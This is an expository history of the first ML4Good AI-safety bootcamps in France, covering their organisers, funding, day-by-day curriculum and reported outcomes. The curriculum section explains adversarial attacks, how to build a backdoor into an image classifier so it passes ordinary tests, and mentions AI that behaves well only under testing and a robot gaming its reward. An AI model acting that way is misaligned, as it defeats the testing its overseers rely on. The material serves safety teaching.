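# The first ML4Good bootcamps in France, 2022–2023

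## Who ran the first ML4Good camps, and for whom?

ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good, or ML4G) is a residential course in deep learning and AI safety that lasts about ten days. Participants live together in a house, program neural networks with teachers' help, and study how advanced AI might do serious harm and what researchers propose to do about it. According to ML4Good's *ml4g is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, the course started in France in 2022 as a project of the non-profit EffiSciences, and camps in Switzerland, Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and Colombia followed. The first two camps were small and held in France for French-speaking students.

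Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, including those behind today's chatbots and image generators. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what people intend.

EffiSciences began in January 2022. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, according to Dana, Ségerie and Berthet's post on the online forum LessWrong about its first year of AI safety work. Its stated purpose was to direct scientific research towards the most pressing problems of the century, and it had chosen to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. In one of its calls for applicants, EffiSciences described itself as "EA-adjacent", meaning close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

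Besides the camp, EffiSciences taught accredited university courses, ran hackathons and hosted talks, and by its own count reached 700 students in a year. Carolina Oliveira, a former ML4Good staff member whom Gaspar interviewed, recalled that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp to find out which got people to commit to AI safety for the long term. Dana and colleagues ranked the camp as their best programme.

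### The students EffiSciences wanted

EffiSciences recruited from both tracks of French higher education, the universities and the grandes écoles. The grandes écoles are selective institutions that students usually enter by competitive examination, often after two years of preparatory classes. Many of the country's engineers and a good share of its mathematicians attend them. When EffiSciences later looked for researchers to supervise student projects, it said its camps were for French university students and that its students came from the country's best engineering schools and universities.

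This was partly because Dana and colleagues believed that France, like other European countries, had many potential AI safety researchers and policy specialists who had never learned about the gravest risks. They also advised other organisers to expect most of their impact to come from a very small number of people, whom they could recognise in advance by their unusual ability or motivation. On that view, a camp for fewer than twenty people makes more sense than a large lecture.

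Oliveira gave a slightly different account of the early audience. She thought it was mainly master's and doctoral students at the university where the founder was based, but she had not been there at the time and said she was partly guessing. The entry requirements were broader, since students with one year of higher education could apply. No published list or breakdown of the 36 participants shows how many were undergraduates or doctoral students, or which schools they came from.

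### The two courses behind the camp

EffiSciences built the camp by condensing parts of two existing courses. The technical half came from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, first held in January 2022. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* advertised three weeks of intensive teaching, from 3 to 22 January, with travel, housing and food paid for. Twenty-eight people took part, according to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022), which advertised about 40 places for a second round that August. Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs and learned how neural networks work by building them from scratch.

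MLAB contained little about alignment itself, which surprised some of its participants. Buck and Nadeau defended this by arguing that alignment research on machine-learning systems needs much the same skills as understanding those systems in general. EffiSciences, however, added a summary of AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading and discussion course on AI safety. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The French camp had to cover more subjects than MLAB in less time. Dana and colleagues thought this was worthwhile because they believed most of a camp's value lay in getting people started in AI safety, and study groups and hackathons could continue the technical training afterwards.

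### When and where the camps took place

Dana and colleagues counted two French camps by mid-2023 but gave no dates or addresses, and no exact date or venue for either has turned up elsewhere. The few other sources are indirect, mainly two calls for applicants and one participant's CV.

In its first call, written in English, EffiSciences invited French speakers to a free camp somewhere in France, at a date still to be fixed. It extended the deadline from 25 June to 2 July. The call doesn't include the year, but a July 2024 copy of EA Forum's *France* topic page lists a post by Alexandre Variengien, "Apply to the Machine Learning For Good bootcamp in France", as two years old. This seems to be the same call, so the deadline was probably in 2022.

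The second call, EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, is in French and undated. The organisers told applicants that the location was undecided but would probably be in the Paris region "comme la dernière fois" (like last time), so at least one camp had already taken place near Paris.

The only recorded month for a founding camp comes from a participant. *CV Yoann Poupart* lists "ML for Good" with EffiSciences under October 2022, in Lyon. The month is probably reliable. The location is less certain, because Poupart studied and worked in Lyon and also gives Lyon as the location of a 2023 research programme based in Berkeley, so he may well have been recording where he lived.

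| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | EffiSciences begins | Documented |
| 2 July 2022 | Extended deadline of the English-language call | Day documented, year inferred |
| 2022, before November | First camp, probably in the Paris region | Inferred |
| October 2022 | Poupart attends a camp | Month documented; venue and place in the sequence unknown |
| November 2022 | EffiSciences starts study groups, most of whose members have already attended a camp | Documented |
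| Between autumn 2022 and mid-2023 | Second camp, possibly the October one | Inferred |
| Mid-2023 | Total stands at two French camps and 36 participants | Documented |
| 31 July to 9 August 2023 | Next French camp, in Chaignes, with a call in English | Documented as an announcement |

The evidence fits at least two accounts. In the simpler one, the English-language call of June 2022 recruited for the first camp, held near Paris that summer, and the French call recruited for the second, which Poupart attended in October. In the other, both calls were for the second camp, and the first had already taken place near Paris in the first half of 2022, within months of EffiSciences' founding. This second account is based on the English call referring readers to a further page of information, and on the French call matching it closely. Both describe a free camp with no fixed location and a date that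 depends on when participants are available.

The first reading seems somewhat more likely, since the English-language call does not mention an earlier camp and an organiser would normally advertise an earlier success. EffiSciences may also have reused one document and updated it between camps. The November study groups do not settle the question, because they had 20 members in all, so "most" means at least 11, and a single camp could have supplied that many.

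### The house, the cost and the entry requirements

According to Dana and colleagues, a camp had two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees, and the organisers usually rented a lodge in the countryside. The reported total of 36 people across two camps, an average of 18 per camp, fits that range. The French call advertised a large rented house, outdoor activities and the company of 20 other people with the same interests. The organisers openly presented friendships and later collaborations as part of the camps' purpose.

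Dana and colleagues wrote of a 10-day bootcamp, while the French call offered nine days. Both figures fit the programme attached to the call, which has an arrival afternoon followed by nine numbered days, making ten calendar days in total.

Participants paid nothing. EffiSciences could also cover their travel, and told applicants that money should not keep anyone away. The camps cost the organisers about €900 per participant, which Dana and colleagues contrasted with the much more expensive MLAB. At that rate, the two camps cost roughly €32,000 in total. The €900 figure comes without a breakdown, so it is unclear whether it includes any pay for the teachers, which could make a large difference for an organisation that ran mostly on volunteers.

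To apply, a student needed strong motivation, a wish to improve the world, a little programming experience, and a level equivalent to at least one year of higher education that included mathematics. Students unsure whether they had enough programming experience were told to apply anyway, and the organisers would look for a solution if it proved a real problem. MLAB also asked for about a year of university-level mathematics, but it was for people who were already strong programmers, and its applicants took online tests and had an interview. The French call required only a form. It is not known how many people applied or how many EffiSciences turned away, so we can't tell how selective the founding camps were.

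### The language of the camps

Nobody who was there has plainly stated which language the teachers used, but the documents suggest that they spoke French and handed out English exercises. The earlier call is in English but was "intended for French speakers". The second is in French, apart from the programme, which is in English because, as the organisers explained, most of the material they would use was in English. Dana and colleagues recommend holding future camps in English and opening them to candidates from abroad, which also suggests that the first camps were taught in French. Since the notebooks and papers were in English, the teachers may have mixed the two languages.

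### The people who ran them

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (or Ségerie, as he signed the 2023 account) is the only person whose part in the camps themselves is well documented. In *CV Segerie 2026*, he states that he designed the curriculum and personally led the first French camps. Other evidence supports his account. He was the contact in the French call, and Oliveira, who later worked for ML4Good, called him the "original curriculum creator". In its profile of him as an AI expert, the OECD describes him as the founder of ML4Good.

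Segerie had an engineering degree from the École nationale des ponts et chaussées and a master's in mathematics and machine learning from ENS Paris-Saclay, both grandes écoles. He headed EffiSciences' AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024. He also knew the American model first-hand. He mentions in a short biography that he was a teaching assistant at MLAB in Berkeley, but does not give the year. He may have taught in the January 2022 round and returned to France with the course fresh in his mind, or in the August round, when he may already have run a camp of his own.

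Each camp had two teachers, so Segerie must have had at least one colleague, whom the record does not name. Léo Dana and Florent Berthet wrote the 2023 account of a year of activities with Segerie, and they credited Siméon Campos, Quentin Didier, Jérémy Andréoletti, Anouk Hannot and Tom David with help. Any of them may have taught or helped with logistics, but writing the account is not evidence of having taught at a camp. Berthet's documented role is general. In a later appeal for funds, EffiSciences named him as its director and as a co-founder of EA France, the national effective altruism association. Variengien's documented part is the EA Forum call.

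### Early money

EffiSciences had outside funding from its first months. Grant databases list about $135,000 in April 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. They also list grants of $9,600 in January 2023 and $205,000 in July 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. On its page for the smaller grant, Open Philanthropy says the money was for programmes that encourage students to research existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and gives AI alignment, biological risks and climate change as example topics. It also calls EffiSciences "a university student group", which probably describes the organisation's first year better than "non-profit" does.

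All three grants were for EffiSciences as a whole, and no published budget shows how much of them went to the camps. The July 2023 grant came after both founding camps, and the January 2023 grant came after at least the first. Only the FTX grant was available in time for a camp in summer or autumn 2022. At €900 per person, both camps together would have cost about a quarter of it.

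## What did participants learn, day by day?

EffiSciences included an indicative programme in the undated French call. Participants would start coding on the first full morning and build a neural network that afternoon. They would then learn to attack and inspect networks, and finish with a small project. No timetable or notes from a camp have turned up to show how closely the teachers followed this programme, but Dana and colleagues describe much the same course in their 2023 account. Students began with PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks. They then built a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, and learned the basics of reinforcement learning and interpretability (the study of what a network computes internally).

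### Training a network

EffiSciences numbered the days D0 to D9. D0 was for "Installation", drinks and a barbecue. "Installation" could mean moving into the house or setting up laptops, and participants would have had to do both.

The plan for D1 was a PyTorch tutorial and a machine-learning quiz in the morning, then building an image classifier called a ResNet in the afternoon. A ResNet slides small filters over an image to detect edges, textures and eventually whole objects. Each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Students were to write the layers themselves instead of downloading a finished model. This prepared them for the many later exercises that involve reading or altering what happens inside particular layers.

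On the morning of D2, students wrote optimisers, the procedures that train a network. Training means adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on example data. A loss function $L$ measures those errors. The simplest optimiser on the programme, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeats this step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all parameters after $t$ steps, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to those parameters, estimated from a small random batch of examples. The learning rate $\alpha$ is positive and sets the size of the step. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small step the opposite way usually lowers the loss.

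SGD uses the same learning rate for every parameter. RMSProp, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in an online lecture and never published as a paper, divides each parameter's learning rate by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients (*An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms*, 2016). RMSProp therefore takes smaller steps than SGD would for parameters with persistently large gradients. Adam, the last of the three, also keeps a running average of the gradients themselves, so steps in a consistent direction build up momentum.

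Both of Adam's averages start at zero and would be too small at first, so Adam corrects them. Under the formulas in *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017), the corrected averages at the first step are $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, and $g_1$ divided by the square root of $g_1^2$ is either 1 or −1. Every parameter with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the same amount, $\alpha$, however large or small its gradient.

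The morning also included a game about hyperparameters, which are settings such as $\alpha$ that people choose before training. According to *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), Adam's main advantages are that it makes fast early progress and is relatively insensitive to these settings, but well-tuned SGD can end up with lower error. For AI safety, it matters more that all three optimisers reduce whatever loss the programmer wrote down, so a better optimiser doesn't fix a loss that is a poor measure of what people want.

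### Attacks and backdoors

On the afternoon of Day 2, participants learned about adversarial attacks, in which someone changes a network's input, usually too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gets it wrong. The network's parameters stay fixed during an attack, whereas training changes the parameters and keeps the data fixed.

EffiSciences did not say in the call which attack students would program. A later ML4Good repository, *ML4G 2.0*, has an exercise labelled "fsgm patch attack", which probably refers to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow and colleagues introduced that method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With $L$ for the loss, the formula in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is:

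$$r = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The attacker adds the perturbation $r$ to the input $x$, whose correct label is $y$. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\theta$ again stands for the parameters, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows to any one input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down. With a larger $\epsilon$, the attack succeeds more often but is easier to see.

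The following example is an illustration and not camp material. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs and the weights (2, −1). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (0.3, 0.4) belongs to class A, and the classifier gets it right:

$$2 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.4 = 0.2$$

The attacker wants a lower score, so each coordinate moves by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. The first has a positive weight and goes down to 0.2. The second has a negative weight and goes up to 0.5. The new score is:

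$$2 \times 0.2 - 1 \times 0.5 = -0.1$$

The predicted class changes from A to B. The score falls by 0.3, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes, 2 + 1. That sum grows with more inputs, even though no single input changes by more than 0.1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to altered inputs because they behave too much like linear models. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of such inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took the success of an attack that needed so little computation as evidence for their explanation.

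Students also had to build a backdoor from scratch. In a typical version, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and gives those images the same wrong label. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's label whenever the mark appears. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since the test images don't contain the mark. Many safety researchers worry that an advanced AI system might similarly behave well in testing and badly in a situation nobody tried.

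### GPT-2 from scratch

D3 was for a single exercise, building GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and predicts the next token. Its central operation is attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives this formula:

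$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors, one per row. $K^T$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, so $QK^T$ contains a score for how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by $V$ gives a weighted average of the values. In "The cat slept because it was tired", the query for "it" might match the key for "cat" well, so the vector for "it" would take in information about the cat.

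Each key vector has $d_k$ entries. Vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores, and when scores are very large, softmax puts almost all the weight on one token, which makes training harder. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this. In the smallest GPT-2, each key has 64 entries, so the divisor is 8. GPT-2 also blocks attention to later tokens, because otherwise it could copy the token it was supposed to predict during training.

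After writing all this, a student has seen that the code contains no list of facts and no explicit rule about honesty. How GPT-2 responds to a question depends on millions of learned parameters, which is why safety researchers want ways to study them.

On the morning of day 4, students experimented with language models and did a programming exercise called "Google retro engineering". "Retro engineering" is probably a literal translation of the French for reverse engineering, but it is unclear what the exercise involved. In the afternoon, they used Hugging Face, a popular library of ready-trained models, and tried interpretability techniques on GPT-2.

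### Reinforcement learning

Day 5 had one morning session, on reinforcement learning, and a free afternoon. Reinforcement learning trains a system (the agent) by letting it try actions and making the behaviour that earns more reward more likely. The reading covered three families of methods. Policy optimisation adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring, and model-based methods predict how the environment will respond.

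Students then programmed vanilla policy gradient, the most basic form of policy optimisation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and here it is a neural network. In its simplest form, the policy gradient is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $J(\theta)$ for the average total reward the policy earns.
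- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.
- $\tau$ is one episode, such as a complete game, and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ is the average over episodes played with the current policy.
- $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken then, and $T$ is the last time step.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation.

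The program runs a batch of episodes, calculates the expression in brackets for each and averages the results. It then moves the parameters in the direction of the gradient to raise the reward. Students could reuse their optimisers from D2 for this step. *Where Did My Optimum Go?* (2018) compares SGD, RMSProp, Adam and several others in this role.

The method is crude because, when all rewards are positive, it strongly reinforces every action in a high-reward episode, including the bad ones. Only averaging over many episodes separates good actions from bad. The formula also uses only the reward, which may not match what the designer intended. If a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera detects no dirt, covering the camera earns as much as cleaning. Alignment researchers study many versions of this problem, and a student who has programmed the update can see how it arises.

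### Looking inside a network

EffiSciences spent half of day 4 and all of day 6 on interpretability. The day 4 session included Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of an image contributed most to a classifier's answer. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each feature map in a late layer affects the score for, say, "boat". It then adds up the maps, weighted by that effect, keeps the positive part and lays the result over the image as a heat map. If the bright area covers the water and not the boat, the network may have learned to recognize water instead of boats, even if its answers are mostly right.

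On D6 students returned to the ResNet for feature visualisation. This technique starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it to make one chosen part of the network respond more strongly. The result may be a pattern of stripes, fur or eyes, which hints at what that part detects. The mathematics is similar to that of the adversarial attack, since both use gradients with respect to the input.

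The afternoon covered language models. GPT-2 converts the vector from its last layer into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of how the prediction develops. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier on a network's internal vectors to see whether they contain certain information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. EffiSciences also listed activation atlases under language, although researchers developed them for image networks. An activation atlas arranges many feature visualisations into a map.

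These techniques are relevant to safety because a system's answers may not reveal why it gave them. The founding camps taught them at an introductory level, and none of the techniques could show that a model was safe.

### Evenings, reading and projects

The technical sessions took up about seven hours a day early in the camp, according to Dana and colleagues. Participants did much of the work as "peer coding", which EffiSciences described as coding in a group, with teachers on hand. In the evenings, the teachers summarised AGISF and gave talks on the AI safety literature, and machine-learning researchers presented their work. The day-by-day programme doesn't list these evening sessions, so the camps covered more safety material than it shows.

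EffiSciences also promised workshops on rationality and forecasting, talks on the history of AI and its possible harms to society, and meetings with experts that might lead to internships. The call has no further detail on the workshops. In forecasting exercises, people usually put probabilities on future events and later check how accurate they were.

On D7 students turned to reading, reviewing the AI safety literature in the morning and discussing "Prosaic vs Theoretical" research agendas in the afternoon. Prosaic alignment research assumes that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's and tries to make those methods safe. Theoretical research looks for more general principles that might hold for any very capable system. Students chose a project on the morning of D8 and worked on it for about a day and a half, from that afternoon through D9.

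### A second version of the programme

EffiSciences published a slightly different outline with the camp's first code repository. The outline survives in EffiSciences' *ai-safety-ml4g*, a copy under another GitHub user's account. The copy's installation commands still point to the original repository, "ML4G", which has not been found, so the copy may differ from it in some details.

The outline has seven days of classes, in nearly the same order as in the French call, followed by three days on projects. It differs mainly on the second day and at the end. The heading for the second day combines optimisation with interpretability and does not mention attacks or backdoors, though it may omit them only because it is so short. Students choose a project on the eighth day, read the literature on it on the ninth and begin group work on the tenth. Not counting the arrival day, the call's version is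 one day shorter but allows more time for the project itself.

It is unclear which version came first. The setup instructions require PyTorch 1.11.0, so EffiSciences wrote them after its release in March 2022. Both documents are plans, and the teachers may have changed either one during a camp.

### Three weeks of MLAB in ten days

EffiSciences said openly that it drew heavily on MLAB. In its English-language call, it promised similar content. (A list of posts linking to Buck and Nadeau's MLAB announcement dates the call to 17 June 2022.) In its call for the summer 2023 camp, it wrote that it had compressed MLAB's technical programme into 10 days. The technical part of the French programme was actually shorter, at six days with one afternoon off.

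At seven hours a day, that makes about 39 hours. MLAB ran for three weeks of eight-hour days, five or six a week according to Buck and Nadeau, for a total of 120 to 144 hours. ML4Good therefore had between a quarter and a third of MLAB's time. The table compares Buck and Nadeau's outline of the first MLAB with the French programme.

| Subject | First MLAB | ML4Good, French call |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch practice | Preparatory exercises, then a program that renders images | Half a day |
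| Image classifier | ResNet from scratch | ResNet from scratch, half a day |
| Optimisers | SGD and others, with hyperparameter searches | SGD, RMSProp and Adam, with a hyperparameter game, half a day |
| How PyTorch computes gradients | Students build a simple copy of part of PyTorch | Not listed |
| Attacks and backdoors | Not listed | Half a day |
| Transformers | BERT and GPT-2 from scratch, then further training of both | GPT-2 from scratch, one day |
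| Training across several processors | Three methods | Not listed |
| Reinforcement learning | Deep Q-learning, policy gradient, use on language models | Policy gradient, half a day |
| Interpretability | ResNet and transformers, over all three weeks | ResNet and GPT-2, a day and a half |
| AI safety | Question sessions with researchers, one optional day | One day of reading and discussion, plus evenings |
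| Projects | Optional fourth week | A day and a half |

EffiSciences saved time partly by dropping whole subjects and partly by going faster. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* describes the plan for another short version of MLAB, a two-week course with a full day each for the ResNet and for optimisers and hyperparameters, two days for reinforcement learning and three for transformer interpretability. ML4Good allowed about half as long for the ResNet and the optimisers, a quarter as long for reinforcement learning and a third as long for transformer interpretability. Only GPT-2 got a full day in both courses. The Oxford course also had two or three teaching assistants for about ten people, whereas ML4Good had two teachers for 16 to 20.

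ML4Good's students probably also needed more help. In the repository, EffiSciences described the course as ambitious but aimed at beginners in machine learning. Even at MLAB, which took stronger programmers, Buck and Nadeau warned that not everyone would finish every exercise. Some ML4Good participants probably didn't finish GPT-2 in a day.

The most important technical omission was probably the exercise on how PyTorch computes gradients. Training, adversarial attacks, Grad-CAM, feature visualisation and policy gradient all depend on gradients, and ML4Good students seem to have relied on the library to compute them. They could still use these techniques, but would have found it harder to understand or fix a calculation that went wrong. They also missed the methods for training large models and the use of reinforcement learning on language models, both of which are useful for research on the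 most capable systems.

Dana and colleagues accepted this loss because they cared more about getting people started than about technical depth. They wanted participants to realise they could be doing meaningful work within two years. They also thought the camp was useful for people interested in AI governance, who needed to understand how the systems worked but not build them. The argument is weaker for future technical researchers, who would have to learn the missing material elsewhere.

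## Did the camps lead people into AI safety work?

By mid-2023, EffiSciences counted 16 of the 36 participants in the founding camps (44%) as "highly involved" in AI safety. It also estimated that the two camps had added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time workers to the field. Both figures come from an account Dana and colleagues published on 30 June 2023, and no outside evaluation has been found. The figures are impressive for a ten-day course with two teachers, but they depend on a loose definition of involvement and on the organisers' guess at what participants would have done otherwise.

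### What EffiSciences counted

Dana and colleagues used "highly involved" and "highly engaged", apparently interchangeably, for people who were convinced that AI safety was a real problem and were working on it in some way. Their examples were further study, writing blog posts, facilitating courses, internships, policy work and SERI MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers. The terms could therefore cover both a student still learning the basics and someone with a policy job. No published breakdown shows how many of the 16 were doing each of these things, or which camp they had attended.

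To put these people on one scale, the organisers estimated a "counterfactual full-time equivalent" for each activity. A counterfactual is what would have happened without the activity. They defined the measure as the amount of full-time work on AI safety that people would do "in the coming months" because of EffiSciences. They gave no formula, but the definition amounts to this:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - b_i)$$

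Here $n$ is the number of people, $w_i$ is the share of a full-time job that person $i$ will spend on AI safety after the camp, and $b_i$ is the share they would have spent without it. A student who will spend half their time on AI safety, and would otherwise have spent a fifth, adds 0.3. Someone who would have worked on it full-time anyway adds nothing but still counts as one of the 16. In this respect, the 7.4 measures the camps' effect better than the 44% does.

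If all of the 7.4 came from the 16 highly involved participants, each added 0.46 of a full-time worker on average. That could mean 16 people working about half-time, or seven who changed careers and nine who changed very little. To explain the figure, Dana and colleagues wrote that 3.7 "new full-time persons" had started working on AI safety after each camp. This is misleading because the measure adds up fractions of people's time and includes work they had not done yet.

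Across all its activities, EffiSciences counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents. The camps accounted for 16 of the 43 people and, if the 23 is also a counterfactual figure, about a third of the work. The 43 include the founders and volunteers of EffiSciences' own AI safety unit. They fit the definition because starting the unit led them to do work they would not otherwise have done, but their inclusion means that not all of the 43 were students EffiSciences had taught. The figures leave out the results of camps that other groups ran with EffiSciences' help, so in that respect they are too low.

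### The cost per worker

The two camps' total cost of about €32,400 comes to €2,025 for each highly involved person and roughly €4,400 for each full-time equivalent.

The second figure is hard to interpret because the measure covers only "the coming months". If that means six months, a full year of extra work cost about €8,800. If the participants stayed in the field for ten years, each year of extra work cost far less. If most of them left after a few months, the camps produced little more than some extra study.

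The reported €900 per participant probably leaves out some costs. Dana and colleagues mentioned the "great amount of work" needed before and during a camp, much of which volunteers may have done unpaid. The organisers also had to write the exercises and choose the participants. For a biosecurity camp, EffiSciences appealed for €3,000 to help with travel and €5,000 to pay the cooks, organisers and teachers at well below the market rate. If the founding camps had the same expenses on top of the €900 per head, each full-time equivalent cost about €6,500.

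Grants for Swiss camps suggest that €900 per person is low but not absurd. Open Philanthropy recommended $21,092 for a 10-day camp run by a student group in Lausanne, while 18 people at €900 each would cost €16,200. A later Swiss camp received about $51,248, according to Good Ventures' *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp* (2023). Neither grant page gives the number of participants, and Switzerland is expensive, so these are only rough checks.

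Even at twice the reported cost, the camps would be a cheap way to bring people into a small field if the estimate of 7.4 is about right. An error in that estimate could affect this conclusion much more than leaving out travel costs.

### Camps, courses and hackathons

The table shows what Dana and colleagues reported for EffiSciences' main teaching and outreach activities, with percentages worked out from their figures.

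| Activity | People | Reported result | Share | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ML4Good camps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% | About €900 each |
| Turing Seminar, three courses | 40 | 5 looking to upskill | 13% | Not given |
| Two EffiSciences hackathons | About 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% | About €12,000 |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact | 4% | Not given |
| Three training days | 45 | Not given | – | €100 for food per event |

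The Turing Seminar was an accredited university course on AI safety, with ten two-hour sessions on what current systems could do, how AI might cause great harm, and interpretability. EffiSciences taught it at ENS Ulm, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA, a master's programme that Dana and colleagues called the most prestigious in France for AI. They reported that five students wanted to learn more and that two would teach the course the following year, but didn't say whether these two were among the five. They admitted that the seminar had not engaged people efficiently, but valued it because it gave EffiSciences credibility with the universities.

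The hackathons asked students to work on the technical problem of keeping a model reliable on data that differ from its training data. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong gave talks at the first, in October 2022. The second was remote and lasted two months. Dana and colleagues thought they had spent too much time and money on both. Next time, they would have students discuss the risks of AI in depth instead of working with PyTorch.

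The share of people who became highly involved was 22 times as high for the camps as for the hackathons. But the hackathons cost only roughly twice as much per highly involved person, at about €4,000, and the camp figure may leave out more of the labour than the hackathon figure does.

The comparison with the seminar is even weaker, because "looking to upskill" and "highly involved" are different results. A student who hopes to learn more has done less than one already on an internship. But further study counted as involvement, so some of the five might have qualified as highly involved if the organisers had used the same label for both groups.

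The participants also differed from the start. EffiSciences wanted strongly motivated applicants for the camp, who had to give up nine or ten days, while students in the Turing Seminar received academic credit and people could attend a talk out of mild curiosity. The organisers believed they could recognise the most promising people in advance. If they were right and chose those people for the camp, it would have had a high success rate even if it had little effect on them.

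Some participants may also have come to the camp through EffiSciences' other activities. Dana and colleagues considered the training days, which condensed the Turing Seminar into one day, a good filter for the camps. A student might attend a talk, then a hackathon and then a camp, and all three might contribute to their decision to work on AI safety. The organisers did not explain how they divided the credit in such cases.

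### How reliable are the figures?

The organisers were judging their own work, and their account ended with a request for funds, so they had good reason to look for successes and credit the camps with them. But they were frank about their failures, including the hackathons, the talks and a set of study groups, so they probably did not invent a good result for the camps. They could still have overestimated how much the camps changed participants' lives.

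The least certain part is the estimate of what people would have done without the camps, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose, for illustration, that the 16 spent an average of 70% of a full-time job on AI safety after the camps. The total of 7.4 then implies that they would have spent about 24% without them. If the true figure was 47%, the camps' effect was half as large. Students who had applied to an AI safety camp might well have found another way into the field, especially after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI much more popular.

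EffiSciences published no figures on applicants who did not attend, and no comparison between their later careers and those of participants. It set the date of at least one camp according to when applicants were free, so some motivated people may have missed it only because they were busy. Their later careers would have given a rough idea of what the participants would have done without a camp.

The follow-up also came only eight months to a year after the camps, if they took place in the summer and October of 2022, as seems most likely. Many participants were probably still studying and had not yet chosen a first job. With only 36 participants, the confidence interval around the 44% figure runs from about 30% to 60%, even if every judgement about the 16 was correct.

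Later statements from EffiSciences add little evidence. In one appeal for funds, EffiSciences wrote that 30 of its 700 students were orienting their careers towards AI safety. In another, on the funding site Manifund in about 2024, members of the same team reported more than 1,000 students but still wrote of "more than 30" people. Neither appeal appears to give separate outcomes for the founding participants.

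*Evaluating the effectiveness of outreach within the EA movement*, a review of outreach by effective altruism groups, argues that short events and programmes often change people's attitudes and behaviour only a little. The founding camps may have been an exception, since ten days in a shared house is more intensive than most such events.

Searches found no first-hand accounts by participants from 2022 or early 2023, only reports about later camps, which had a revised programme. Yoann Poupart's CV lists a camp in 2022 and a research programme in 2023. That sequence fits the path EffiSciences hoped for, but the CV doesn't show whether the camp led to the research programme.

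### After the camps

EffiSciences had justified the short course partly by its plan to continue the training afterwards. In November 2022 it started the Lovelace programme, which put students into four study groups of five to work on AI safety projects. Members were supposed to meet every week and hold each other to account, so that they would need less mentoring.

This did not work. The groups that met online had trouble finding times and soon stopped meeting. Some students ran out of time or motivation once they were on their own. They could ask EffiSciences for help but didn't. Dana and colleagues recommended that anyone trying again should set reading or tasks for each week, encourage weekly meetings and provide a mentor at least every three weeks. They had more success with Friday meetings in person at ENS Ulm, where people worked side by side after a talk and discussion. Attendance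 grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months.

The failure matters for the camps' results because most Lovelace members were former participants. They had recently spent ten days on AI safety and were interested enough to join a study group, but not all of them kept going.

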